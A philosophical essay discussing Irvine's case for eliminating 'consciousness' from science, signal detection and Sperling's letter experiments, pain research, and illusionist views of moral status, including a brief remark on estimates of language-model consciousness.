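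Paßler (2023) wants to keep the concept but describes the same disorder in *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*. Almost every part of the brain has at least some studies linking it to consciousness. One study found that brain activity up to 50 milliseconds before a faint stimulus appeared predicted whether people would see it. This activity probably made the brain more responsive, since it could hardly have been an experience of something that had not happened yet.

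The case for I3 depends on scientists wanting the members of a category to share properties because of a common mechanism, so that what they learn about some members holds for others. Many researchers treat people as conscious of whatever they can report. Irvine argues that reporting has no single mechanism, because detecting a light, naming a letter and rating one's own certainty each draw on a different mixture of sensory processing, attention and decision-making.

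Scientists often keep a word after dividing what it refers to into several kinds. Psychologists now distinguish several kinds of memory, and biologists have several definitions of a species. The kinds of species still resemble what people meant by the word, but Irvine thinks the concept of consciousness "simply shatters" under investigation. She thinks scientists could drop it easily. They have long called perception without awareness "subliminal", and the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness dates only from 1994.

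Irvine would remove the word "consciousness" from science and from any philosophy that relies on science, but keep it in everyday talk, where context usually makes its meaning clear. If a lorry driver steers safely for an hour and remembers none of it, people can say that he was conscious of the road in one sense and not in another. Her conclusion is compatible with consciousness existing.

### How this differs from behaviourism

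Behaviourists also wanted psychologists to stop talking about consciousness. Around 1900, some psychologists trained observers to describe their own minds, and the observers disagreed about whether all thoughts consist of images. Neither side could check the other's evidence. Behaviourists decided that psychology should study only what everyone can observe. B. F. Skinner accepted that inner states might exist, but thought them "not relevant in a functional analysis" of behaviour.

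Irvine objects to the term "consciousness" because it covers too many different processes, and she would object to an equally vague word for behaviour. She does not object to inner states, and most of her replacements are inner processes, such as attention and decision-making, which scientists infer from behaviour and brain activity. She also keeps reports as evidence, provided that researchers say what kind of report they collected.

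Some researchers today take a position between the two. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues wrote in 2006 that science cannot yet address whether someone had an experience she had no way to report. Irvine and Sprevak describe how this view can lead a researcher to stop talking about phenomenal consciousness and study only access consciousness. Irvine's argument goes further because it also applies to access consciousness.

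### Does disagreement between measures show that there is nothing to measure?

Thermometers also used to give conflicting readings. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that match at the freezing and boiling points of water can differ in between. Physicists responded by improving their instruments and their theory together until the readings converged, rather than concluding that temperature did not exist.

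Irvine answers that measures of consciousness do not converge in this way. Measures that agree usually test the same behaviour, so their agreement is no surprise. Consciousness researchers also refuse to revise their categories in light of their results. Psychologists who find that one ability can survive without another normally revise their account of both, but consciousness researchers find such cases all the time and still sort every process into conscious and unconscious.

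This is a fair criticism, but it shows only that the measures have not yet converged. Benjamin Kozuch (2013), reviewing the book that grew out of Irvine's thesis, thinks she has found real faults in the field but has not proved that a science of consciousness is impossible. He objects especially to her argument about content. Researchers often look for a stage of brain processing that carries the same information as a person's experience. Irvine thinks they will never find one, because experience seems unified and coherent, while the brain processes a scene in several overlapping streams that sometimes contradict each other. Kozuch replies that a coherent selection from these streams could match the experience. He adds that materialists should expect a match, since whatever in the brain underlies an experience of red presumably represents red.

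### The proposed replacements

Irvine's replacements are capacities that scientists already study.

| Replacement | What it helps to explain | How scientists measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | How well people can tell one stimulus from another, or from nothing | Forced choices, which yield the measure d′ |
| Attention | Why people miss obvious things while they are busy with something else | Whether people notice a stimulus when the task or the focus of their attention changes |
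| Wakefulness | Why people respond when awake but not in deep sleep or a coma | Responsiveness and the electrical activity of the brain |
| Access and report | Which information people can use in speech, planning and action | Free descriptions, and tasks that require people to control a response |
| Confidence | How well people know when their own judgements are right | Ratings or bets after each answer, which researchers compare with accuracy |

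These capacities can vary independently. In one experiment on attention, people count the basketball passes made by a team in white shirts, and many fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit who walks among the players. They are awake, and they could easily tell a gorilla from a basketball player if asked to look. A scientist can explain their failure as an effect of attention without deciding whether they had an unnoticed experience of the gorilla.

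Experiments on control show why a researcher has to describe her test precisely. Troy Visser and Philip Merikle showed people a word such as "reason", followed by the letters "rea", and asked them to complete the letters to make a *different* word, such as "reader". People could usually do this if "reason" had stayed on the screen for 250 milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds they tended to write "reason", as though the word had influenced them without their knowing it. But when the experimenters offered them money, people did much better in conditions where they had previously failed, and later researchers got a similar improvement by offering two answers to choose from. Either the money made people conscious of a word they would otherwise have missed, or the original task had measured effort as well as consciousness.

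### Two observers with the same sensitivity

Suppose Anna and Ben each watch a screen for 200 trials. A faint light appears on 100 of them, and on every trial they say whether they saw it.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| "Seen" when there was a light (hits) | 69% | 50% |
| "Seen" when there was no light (false alarms) | 31% | 16% |
| Total number of "seen" answers | 100 | 66 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.00 | 0.99 |

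Signal detection theory, which Phillips used to reinterpret blindsight, assumes that each trial gives the observer some amount of evidence for a light. The amount varies randomly, but on average it is greater when there is a light. The observer says "seen" whenever the evidence passes a certain level, the criterion. The measure d′ is the distance between the average evidence with a light and the average evidence without one, in standard deviations. If the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread in both cases, then

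d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve. For Anna, d′ is 0.50 − (−0.50) = 1.00. For Ben, it is 0 − (−0.99) = 0.99. They are equally good at telling light from darkness, and Ben says "seen" less often because his criterion is stricter. If the average evidence is 0 without a light and 1 with one, Anna's criterion is at 0.5 and Ben's is at about 1.

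They experienced the same amount if d′ measures experience, but Anna experienced more if reports measure it. However, 31 of her reports came when there was no light. On those trials, she may have seemed to see a faint light, or she may only have been willing to guess.

We cannot tell from these figures whether Ben sees as much as Anna but is more cautious, or is equally cautious but sees less. Suppose his criterion is the same as Anna's, at 0.5, but everything looks a little fainter to him, so that his evidence is half a unit lower on every trial, with or without a light. His evidence then averages 0.5 with a light and −0.5 without one. He will say "seen" on 50% of the trials with a light and 16% of those without, the same percentages as before.

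Irvine describes a historical case of this kind. People in early experiments needed a longer look to read out a swear word than a neutral word such as "shot". Psychologists inferred that the mind perceived swear words unconsciously and then repressed them. Signal detection theorists offered a simpler explanation, which was that people perceived both kinds of word equally well but wanted to be surer before they said something rude to the experimenter.

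Confidence ratings could let Anna admit that many of her answers may have been guesses, but each rating is another decision with its own criterion. They also differ from visibility ratings. *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* considers people who are confident about which way a faint pattern was tilted but report that they did not see it. One proposed explanation is that they can access the tilt but none of the pattern's other features.

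A realist can accept all of this and still think there is a fact about what Ben experienced. The example shows that these measures do not reveal that fact, which is enough for I2 but not for the claim that there is no such fact. Irvine needs only I2 and I3. A scientist can use Ben's sensitivity and criterion to predict how he will answer if someone pays him for every hit, without mentioning what the light looked like.

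### Did Sperling's observers see every letter?

People who glimpse a page of letters often say they saw all of them but can name only a few. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, tested whether people really take in more than they can report. He showed five observers arrays of up to twelve letters or digits, usually for 50 milliseconds. When they had to write down everything they had seen, they got 4.3 items right on average, and the best observer got about 5.2. In a test with six or eight letters, they did about as well after seeing the letters for 15 milliseconds as for 500.

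Sperling then asked for only part of the array. After the letters had gone, a tone signaled which row the observer should report. She could not know the row in advance, so her score on it was a fair sample of what she had available from the whole array. According to Emory University's *Iconic Memory*, if an observer can report three or four letters from any of three rows, then nine to twelve letters must have been available. *The Spatial and Temporal Construction of Confidence in the Visual Scene* reports that only three to five items remain after about a second.

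Block argues that the observers are right when they say they saw all the letters. On his view, they had phenomenal experience of every letter but could hold only about four in the "workspace", the system that makes information available for report and reasoning. Phenomenal experience therefore "overflows" access. *Visual Attention Modulates Phenomenal Consciousness* quotes his claim that "the capacity of phenomenology is greater than that of the workspace". An observer could have reported any of the letters if the tone had picked out its row, but not all of them, so Block is not claiming that some letters were inaccessible.

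Dehaene and colleagues think the impression of detail is an illusion. According to *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*, their view is that people can attend to any detail they like, and so wrongly believe that they experience every detail at once. In *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition*, Brown (2014) defends a higher-order theory, on which a person has a conscious experience only if she represents herself as being in the relevant state. On such a theory, the brain could store the shape of a letter without the person experiencing it.

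Irvine explains the observers' remarks by distinguishing two visual processes. One quickly gives a person the gist of a scene, such as "three rows of letters", while the other identifies particular items and needs attention. The gist is enough to make someone say she saw the whole array. The tone then directs her attention to one row while some sensory information about it remains. The same account explains why people who feel they have seen a whole picture may miss a change to a large object in it.

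The experiment shows that detailed information about most of the letters was briefly available. The observers' remarks suggest that the array looked full of letters to them, but it could look that way without each letter appearing to have a definite shape, as a distant crowd can look full of faces. Block needs the stronger claim that the observers experienced the particular shapes, and neither the scores nor the remarks establish it.

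Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, looked for better evidence in people's confidence. They showed 101 participants a ring of letters for 250 milliseconds, then asked them where one letter had been and how sure they were of their answers. The question came either a quarter of a second after the letters disappeared, when the brief sensory store was still available, or eight seconds after, when participants had to rely on working memory. They adjusted the number of letters so that participants were about equally accurate in both conditions.

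People could deal with more letters when the question came early, as Sperling's results suggest, but their confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy. An earlier study found no such difference, but its cue pointed to the item in question and may have drawn attention to it. Comay and colleagues conclude that people have less conscious access to what is in the sensory store, which counts against the view that experience is rich. People were also less confident about the early questions. Comay and colleagues had expected them to be overconfident, which would have helped explain why experience seems so rich.

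These results count against Block only if people judge their own accuracy better when they are more conscious of what they are judging. The researchers assume this, but a defender of overflow can deny it. Someone might experience every letter vividly for a moment and still judge poorly whether she has remembered where the K was. Irvine could report the same results without the assumption by saying that the sensory store holds more than working memory but loses its contents faster, and that people are worse at telling when they are right if they rely on it.

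Block and others have proposed an indirect test for experience that people do not report. Researchers could find a type of brain activity that occurs whenever people are clearly conscious of something, and then look for it in cases where people report nothing. Irvine and Sprevak object that finding the activity there could mean either that the person had an experience she could not report or that the activity can occur without experience. Reports could not decide between these explanations, because the test is for cases in which there are none.

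### Pain as a test of replacement

It may be easy to do without the experience of letters on a screen, since they matter little to anyone, but pain is a harder test. A woman who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away and will probably say she did so because it hurt. Baetu argues in *Pain in Psychology, Biology and Medicine* that this explanation is false. Emotions and expectations can affect the withdrawal reflex, but it is involuntary, and a nerve circuit is enough to explain it. The reflex occurs even in animals after surgeons have disconnected the upper part of the brain.

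But Baetu argues, much as Chalmers does about experience in general, that pain is something to be explained rather than a posit, and that scientists can measure it whether or not it causes such movements. In 1994 the International Association for the Study of Pain defined it as an unpleasant experience that people associate with, or describe in terms of, damage to the body. Margo McCaffery gave clinicians a simpler rule in 1968, that pain is "whatever the experiencing person says it is".

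Researchers can check people's ratings of their pain, so this rule is less trusting than it sounds. The ratings fall when patients receive painkillers, and patients from different backgrounds tend to group words for pain in similar ways. Baetu concludes that there is no scientific reason to eliminate pain as patients report it. He adds that when a patient rates her pain at five out of ten, researchers can treat her rating as the value of a variable without accepting that there is a non-physical thing in her mind.

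Brain research has not made people's pain ratings redundant. In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues predicted these ratings quite accurately from people's brain activity while something hot touched their skin. A later study by the same group found that some brain activity matched the ratings even though it did not vary with the strength of the stimulus. Anyone who had treated the ratings as a crude measure of heat would have dismissed this activity as noise. The researchers looked for it because they took the ratings to measure pain, though an eliminativist can still describe the result as a link between brain activity and what people say, without mentioning how anything felt.

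Dennett attacked the concept of pain in a 1978 essay, *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*. People ordinarily believe that pain is awful by nature, and also that anyone who sincerely says she is in pain must be right. Yet some patients who have taken morphine or had a lobotomy say that they are still in pain but no longer mind it. The two beliefs cannot both be true, because if these patients are right, they have pain that is not awful. Dennett concluded that the ordinary concept is incoherent and that nothing could fit it, which is why he thought nobody could build a computer that feels pain.

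The patients show that one of the two beliefs is false. But people can give up a false belief about pain and still believe in pain, just as astronomers gave up the belief that the stars are fixed in spheres and still believed in stars. Baetu recommends treating definitions of pain as descriptions that researchers can revise. The obvious revision is to separate how strong a pain is from how much it bothers the patient, and to ask about each. This resembles what Irvine recommends for consciousness, but both new questions are still about what the patient feels.

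Baetu also discusses another of Dennett's arguments, that when people talk about pain, they are talking about a whole person and cannot analyse the pain into parts. A scientist who wants to know how pain works has to describe nerves and brain processes instead, which Dennett thinks changes the subject. Baetu replies that scientists usually explain a thing by finding its causes, not by showing that it is identical to something else. If brain processes cause pain, describing them does not replace it. An identity theorist would reject this reply but would also deny that the scientist had changed the subject, because identity theorists think the brain process is the pain.

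### What are the measures measures of?

Defenders of experience can argue that scientists need the concept in order to choose and correct their measures. Paßler warns that researchers who replace experience with something easier to measure may forget what they meant to study. He accepts that reports are unreliable for faint and brief stimuli, but points out that even sceptics trust them in ordinary conditions. If someone looks at a bright red square for several seconds and says that she sees it, nobody worries about her criterion for saying so.

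He therefore proposes using the easy cases to rule things out. A researcher can keep a person's experience the same while changing something else, such as whether the person has to report it. If some brain activity disappears when the person no longer has to report the square but plainly still sees it, that activity belongs to reporting, not seeing. This method uses the concept of experience to correct the theory that consciousness is whatever goes with report, which no single measure could do.

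Irvine could reply that the researcher knows the experience stayed the same only from other reports, such as what people say when asked afterwards. This is true, but the method is not circular, because a report made in easy conditions can be good evidence about a moment when nobody was reporting. The method would fail if people's experience changed whenever they stopped reporting it, but there is little reason to believe that it does. The method still does not settle the hard cases, such as Ben and the uncued letters.

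Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, takes the opposite approach and models conscious access while leaving experience aside. Yang proposes that the senses represent the world by smoothly varying quantities, that language and reasoning need discrete symbols, and that conscious access translates the first into the second. Yang predicts a measurable shift in brain activity from patterns that reflect small differences to patterns that reflect only categories. Yang compares this strategy to that of Newton, who described gravity mathematically without saying what it was. A large 2025 experiment comparing two leading theories of consciousness gives the strategy some support, because defenders of both theories found partial confirmation in the results. Yang blames such stalemates on theorists' attempts to say what consciousness is as well as what it does.

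If the model succeeds, it will explain how people put what they see into words, which is one of the capacities on Irvine's list. Like Newton's theory, which did not show that nobody should ask what gravity is, the model would not show that the other questions are meaningless. Yang does not say that questions about experience are meaningless either.

In their 2026 editorial on the end of qualia, Balconi and colleagues give some support to each side. They describe a study in which Troncoso and colleagues combined a face-to-face meeting, detailed interviews and statistical analysis to distinguish four patterns of response to another person's suffering, from withdrawal to calm and compassionate support. The interviews revealed how a response developed over time and what it involved bodily, which ordinary questionnaires miss. Introspection can therefore produce results that researchers can check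 and revise, contrary to what behaviourists thought. But Balconi and colleagues end by suggesting that qualia may be a pseudoproblem, like the old question of how fast the earth moves through the ether. They remark that nobody has ever run into a quale as people run into "a rock, a color or a pain". Since pain is on that list, the suggestion is that scientists could drop qualia and keep pain.

Irvine's list also has trouble with dreams. A dreaming woman is asleep, cannot tell what is going on around her, and cannot report anything until she wakes. She would score close to zero on most of the list's measures, yet a dream was one of Schwitzgebel's clearest examples of an experience. Irvine could add dreaming as one more capacity and measure it by brain activity and by what people report when they wake. A realist will ask why anyone would study it alongside seeing and pain, if not because there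 is something it is like to dream. Irvine can answer that scientists do not need to study the three together and will make better progress by studying each alone.

The concept of experience seems harder to give up in the case of anaesthesia. In a 1978 essay, Dennett recalls that in the 1940s some doctors operated on patients using only curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles. The patients lay still and silent, but afterwards complained that they had felt everything. Dennett then imagines adding a drug that wipes out the memory of the operation, so that patients would neither move nor speak during it, nor complain later. An eliminativist would be right to look for the brain activity that normally goes with high ratings of pain, but she would have to say what that activity was a sign of, since the patient could neither show nor report it.

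## What would replace experience in judgements of moral status

Surgeons who used curare, a paralytic, as an anaesthetic did something terrible to their patients, and the obvious explanation is that the operations hurt. So even if scientists can do without the concept of phenomenal experience, people who decide how to treat patients and animals may still need it. Some realists go further and argue that experience must exist because suffering matters.

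V1. Suffering matters for its own sake only because of how it feels.

V2. Without phenomenal experience, nothing would feel like anything to anyone.

V3. So without phenomenal experience, no suffering would matter for its own sake.

V4. Some suffering does matter for its own sake.

V5. So there is phenomenal experience.

Strawson, quoted by Frankish, writes that if illusionists are right, "no one has ever really caused anyone any pain", in spite of torture, famine and genocide. The argument does not affect Brandom, whose doubts concern only perceptual experience. Irvine could accept V5, because she wants to remove a word from science, not deny that anyone suffers. Illusionists have to reject one of the argument's premises or accept that no suffering matters.

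V1 requires both that the feel of pain is bad in itself and that nothing else about suffering is bad in itself. In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* (2019), Kammerer tests each claim with an imaginary case. In one, Piotr has a rare disease. Every night he wakes and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. By morning he has forgotten it, and it leaves no trace on his character. The hour still seems very bad, and it seems bad because of how Piotr feels.

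Zombie Piotr has the same disease and brain states as Piotr but no phenomenal experience. For an hour each night he judges that everything is awful and wants it to stop, in the sense that his brain does whatever Piotr's does when Piotr judges and wants these things. Kammerer thinks this hour is bad too, though less bad than Piotr's. If he is right, V1 is false.

A realist can make the weaker claim that *most* of the badness of suffering comes from how it feels. Kammerer, an illusionist, takes this claim seriously. If phenomenal pain would be bad in itself, but real pain has no phenomenal properties, then real pain is as bad as people think only if something else about it makes up for exactly the missing badness. He calls that an "amazing coincidence". In 2019 he therefore leaned towards accepting that pain is bad but not as bad as people think, which might mean that torture and factory farming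 are not quite as bad either.

### Grading concern by what a mind does

Sneddon and colleagues (2014) list signs of pain in different kinds of animal in a table, and treat the signs as evidence of an experience that an animal either has or lacks. Tomasik discusses the table in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, and thinks the signs are part of what "pain" means. If asked whether insects feel pain, he would describe what their nervous systems do instead of answering yes or no. He grants that the processing inside an animal matters more than its outward behaviour, so someone who has watched an animal closely can still be unsure how much it suffers.

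Tomasik's main example is a fish suffocating on the deck of a boat. Signals that the fish would normally act to avoid are spreading through its brain, its fear system is releasing stress hormones, and it is searching for a way to escape. Tomasik says he feels almost as much empathy when he reads such a list as when he imagines the fish in agony.

On this approach, moral concern comes in degrees and has no obvious cutoff. Tomasik extends a little concern to bacteria and plants, and he allows that the simplest physical processes might also count for something. He thinks how much anyone cares about such processes is a matter of choice.

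But he does not want people to think only in this way. Someone who looks at brains as physical objects may come to value them for being complex or interesting, which has little to do with ethics. To appreciate how awful torture is, he writes, we have to imagine ourselves in the victim's position. He recommends combining both ways of thinking and adjusting each in light of the other.

A realist will say that this advice concedes that the description leaves something out, since otherwise nobody would need to imagine anything. Tomasik can answer that people need imagination because of how human sympathy works. He cites evidence from Anthony Jack and colleagues that people have trouble reasoning about minds and about physical mechanisms at the same time. That explains why a brain scan doesn't make us feel sympathy, but Tomasik still needs an account of what makes a process bad, to explain why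 the fish's fear should count against what is happening to it while its digestion does not.

### Keeping pain and its badness

Frankish thinks that V1 and V2 use "feels" in different senses. People agree on clear examples of pain, such as the state someone enters when punched on the nose, and they agree that pain feels bad. Realists add that this state has an aspect that exists only for the person in it. If "feels" refers to that aspect in V2, it must refer to that aspect in V1 too, and then not everyone would accept V1.

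Frankish holds that pain is bad because of what it does to us. It gives us a powerful sense that part of the body is being harmed, seizes our attention, disrupts our thinking, makes us desperate for relief, and leaves us helpless and afraid. He thinks these reactions make up the pain, so he still calls pain intrinsically bad, meaning bad in itself and not just because it leads to something else.

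Frankish also explains why Zombie Piotr seems better off than Piotr. When he imagines Piotr's hour, he recalls his own worst pain, imagines it being worse, and adds the thought that it is irreducibly subjective. For Zombie Piotr's hour, he thinks only of a few labels such as "desire" and "judgement", so it seems less terrible. But if illusionism is true, the pain he recalled was a functional state, and Zombie Piotr is in the same kind of state.

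This shows that an illusionist need not trust the comparison, but it gives a realist no reason to distrust it. Frankish's next argument does not assume illusionism. He asks us to imagine the feel of pain without any of the reactions. Piotr would be in agony while lying relaxed and thinking pleasant thoughts, with no wish for relief and no belief that he was in pain. Frankish cannot imagine this, and he does not think it would be worse than having all the reactions without the feel.

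Kammerer's 2019 paper contains a case that supports the opposite view. Andrei's brain and behaviour are exactly like Piotr's, but he feels bliss for an hour each night. Kammerer finds it extremely intuitive that Andrei's hour is not as bad as Piotr's. Yet Andrei judges that he is in agony and wants it to stop as much as Piotr does. Both cases separate how a state feels from everything the person thinks and wants while in it, and it is doubtful that anyone has reliable intuitions about such a person.

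### An ethics based on desires

In *Ethics without sentience* (2022), Kammerer argues that phenomenal experience should not decide which creatures matter, whether or not it exists. He compares its role in ethics to that of the will of God, which people agreed they had to obey while disagreeing about what it was and how anyone could know it.

If illusionists are right, phenomenal experience does not exist, so it cannot give anyone moral status. Kammerer therefore directs two arguments at materialists who think it exists but differs from how it seems.

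To illustrate the argument from indeterminacy, Kammerer supposes in his 2024 reply to Leonard Dung that human experiences are pieces of information that the cortex broadcasts to systems for decision and language. Some animals may broadcast information without a cortex, and others may have a cortex but no language. If experience is nothing more than such processes, and introspection gives no accurate description of it to compare them with, there may be no fact about whether an animal's processes are similar enough to count. People would have to decide how to use the word "experience", and Kammerer thinks that a creature's moral status cannot depend on such a decision. Dung replies that the concept of experience may include enough functional conditions to pick out a single property. Kammerer doubts this because the processes share many properties, and several of them seem equally good candidates.

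The argument from justification concerns how people know that pain is bad. They are surer of this than of most moral claims because they seem to find the badness in the pain itself. But if introspection misrepresents what pain is, it may also misrepresent its value. The belief that pain is bad would then be a moral conviction like any other, and people have confidently held false ones, as most ancient Greeks did about slavery.

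Kammerer proposes that pain is bad because the creature in pain wants it to stop, often intensely, and does not get what it wants. He thinks scientists can define desires by their function and find out which creatures have them. Desires range from a bacterium's crude response to what is good or bad for it, which counts as a desire on some views, to a person's caring about something and wanting to go on caring about it. Kammerer thinks that more sophisticated desires matter more. He warns against looking for a new property to divide the creatures that matter from those that do not.

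Kammerer's replacement is open to a version of his own first argument. Whether a bacterium desires anything seems to depend on how we define "desire", just as whether a fish is conscious may depend on how we define "conscious". Kammerer answers that once we have a functional definition, there is a fact about which creatures meet it. But someone has to choose the definition, and a believer in experience could choose a functional definition of pain in the same way. Kammerer's view has an advantage mainly because it lets concern vary by degree, so less depends on where we draw the line. Frankish's view has the same advantage and keeps the word "conscious". He would place each creature in a "consciousness space" according to what it is sensitive to and how it reacts, and then ask how we should care about it, not whether we should.

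### A fish, a patient and a zombie

Three cases show how these views differ: Tomasik's fish, a patient on morphine who says he is still in pain but no longer minds it, and a zombie with a broken leg who begs a passer-by for help.

| | The fish | The patient | The zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist who accepts V1 | Its suffering matters if there is something it is like to be the fish | His pain is bad only if it still feels bad | Nothing that happens to it is bad for its own sake |
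| Tomasik | It matters to some degree, depending on what its brain is doing | Less is wrong, because fewer of the processes involved in suffering are going on | It matters as much as a person with the same brain |
| Frankish | It matters in the way and to the degree that its reactions indicate | Most of what made the pain bad has gone | It is in pain, and the pain is as bad as a person's |
| Kammerer, on desires | It matters because it wants to escape | His pain is bad only if he wants it to stop | Its frustrated desires matter |

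The realist may never find out whether the fish matters. Frankish objects that evolution could not have shaped human sympathy to track a property that nobody can observe in others. If moral status depended on such a property, we would have no reason to trust our moral instincts about other creatures. He compares this to an economics in which the value of goods depended on a hidden essence with no reliable connection to their price. The objection shows that V1 would be very hard to live by, but it doesn't show that V1 is false.

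The patient is a problem for V1 if "how it feels" means the quality he still reports. A realist will say that the pain has lost its unpleasantness, which was part of how it felt. But if the pain is unpleasant exactly when the patient dislikes it, it is unclear why the feel should matter rather than the dislike. Kammerer makes a similar point about a masochist who enjoys her pain and wants it to continue.

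The same patient also shows how Frankish's view differs from the desire-based view. Suppose he calmly wants the pain to stop because it keeps reminding him of his illness. His desire is frustrated, but he has hardly any of the reactions that Frankish lists. The desire-based view can give a calm wish less weight than a desperate one, but the two differ largely in those reactions.

The views differ most about the zombie. The realist might still help it, because he cannot tell it from a person. But if he knew for certain that it was a zombie, V1 would give him no reason to help it for its own sake, even though its begging would have the same physical causes as a person's. Tomasik and Frankish see no difference that could matter, because on their view the zombie has as much capacity to suffer as anyone else. In 2019 Kammerer would have added that a being with real phenomenal pain, if one existed,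 would be worse off than the zombie.

Real artificial systems raise the same issue. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that current language models are conscious under different assumptions, and got results from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They present this range as a measure of how much the assumptions matter. If moral status requires phenomenal experience, a decision about these systems has to wait until the disagreement over those assumptions is resolved, and a mistake could mean either neglecting vast suffering or diverting resources from people and animals that need them.

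*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues instead that an agent with no phenomenal experience could have moral status because of its "moral powers". In a comment on the ethics of insects and other arthropods, Levy proposes more generally that mental states which may lack phenomenal properties can do much to give a creature moral standing, and that there is less room for doubt about whether a creature has them. Neither proposal implies that a machine matters just because it begs for help, since it might produce the words without wanting anything. The zombie, by contrast, has everything inside it that makes a person beg.

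### Does feeling come back under another name?

Each replacement uses words that people normally use for feelings. Tomasik describes the fish using the phrase "powerful memories of a terrible experience", which is the sort of phrase his approach was meant to replace. He could say instead that changes in the fish's brain will make it avoid similar situations, but that sounds much less bad. Frankish describes people in pain as restless, anxious and fearful, and explains in a note that he means functional states.

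Kammerer suspects that desire has the same problem. When people agree that pain is bad because we want it to stop, they may be thinking of a *felt* want. To test this, he compares Piotr with Zombie Piotr, who wants the same thing in the functional sense. He cannot make himself think that Zombie Piotr's hour is exactly as bad as Piotr's. A chess program raises the same worry, since it wants to win in a thin sense but nobody pities it when it loses.

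An illusionist can reply that the chess program lacks far more than felt experience. Losing does not frighten it or keep it from thinking about other things, and it has no body to protect. Each such feature we add makes it harder to be indifferent to the program, and Frankish would say that once we have added them all, we have described suffering. A realist will say that we have described only a more convincing zombie. But to show that something is still missing, the realist has to appeal to V1 or to the intuition behind it.

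So feeling does come back, in the everyday sense in which the patient on morphine feels better than before. Frankish can welcome this, because he never wanted to remove pain. It is more awkward for someone who wants to drop the concept of feeling from ethics altogether, because we can't tell from a list of separate capacities which combinations are bad for a creature, and we already use "suffering" to pick those out.

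Kammerer's argument from justification applies here too. If introspection cannot show that pain is bad, something else must show that a frustrated desire is bad. In 2019 he suggested empathy, by which one person might directly grasp that another's pain is bad, but he noted that people can also feel empathy for inanimate objects. He expected justifying such claims to be the hardest part of the problem for illusionists. It is easier for realists who think that introspection reveals what pain is, but realists who accept that introspection misleads us about the nature of pain need another justification as much as he does.
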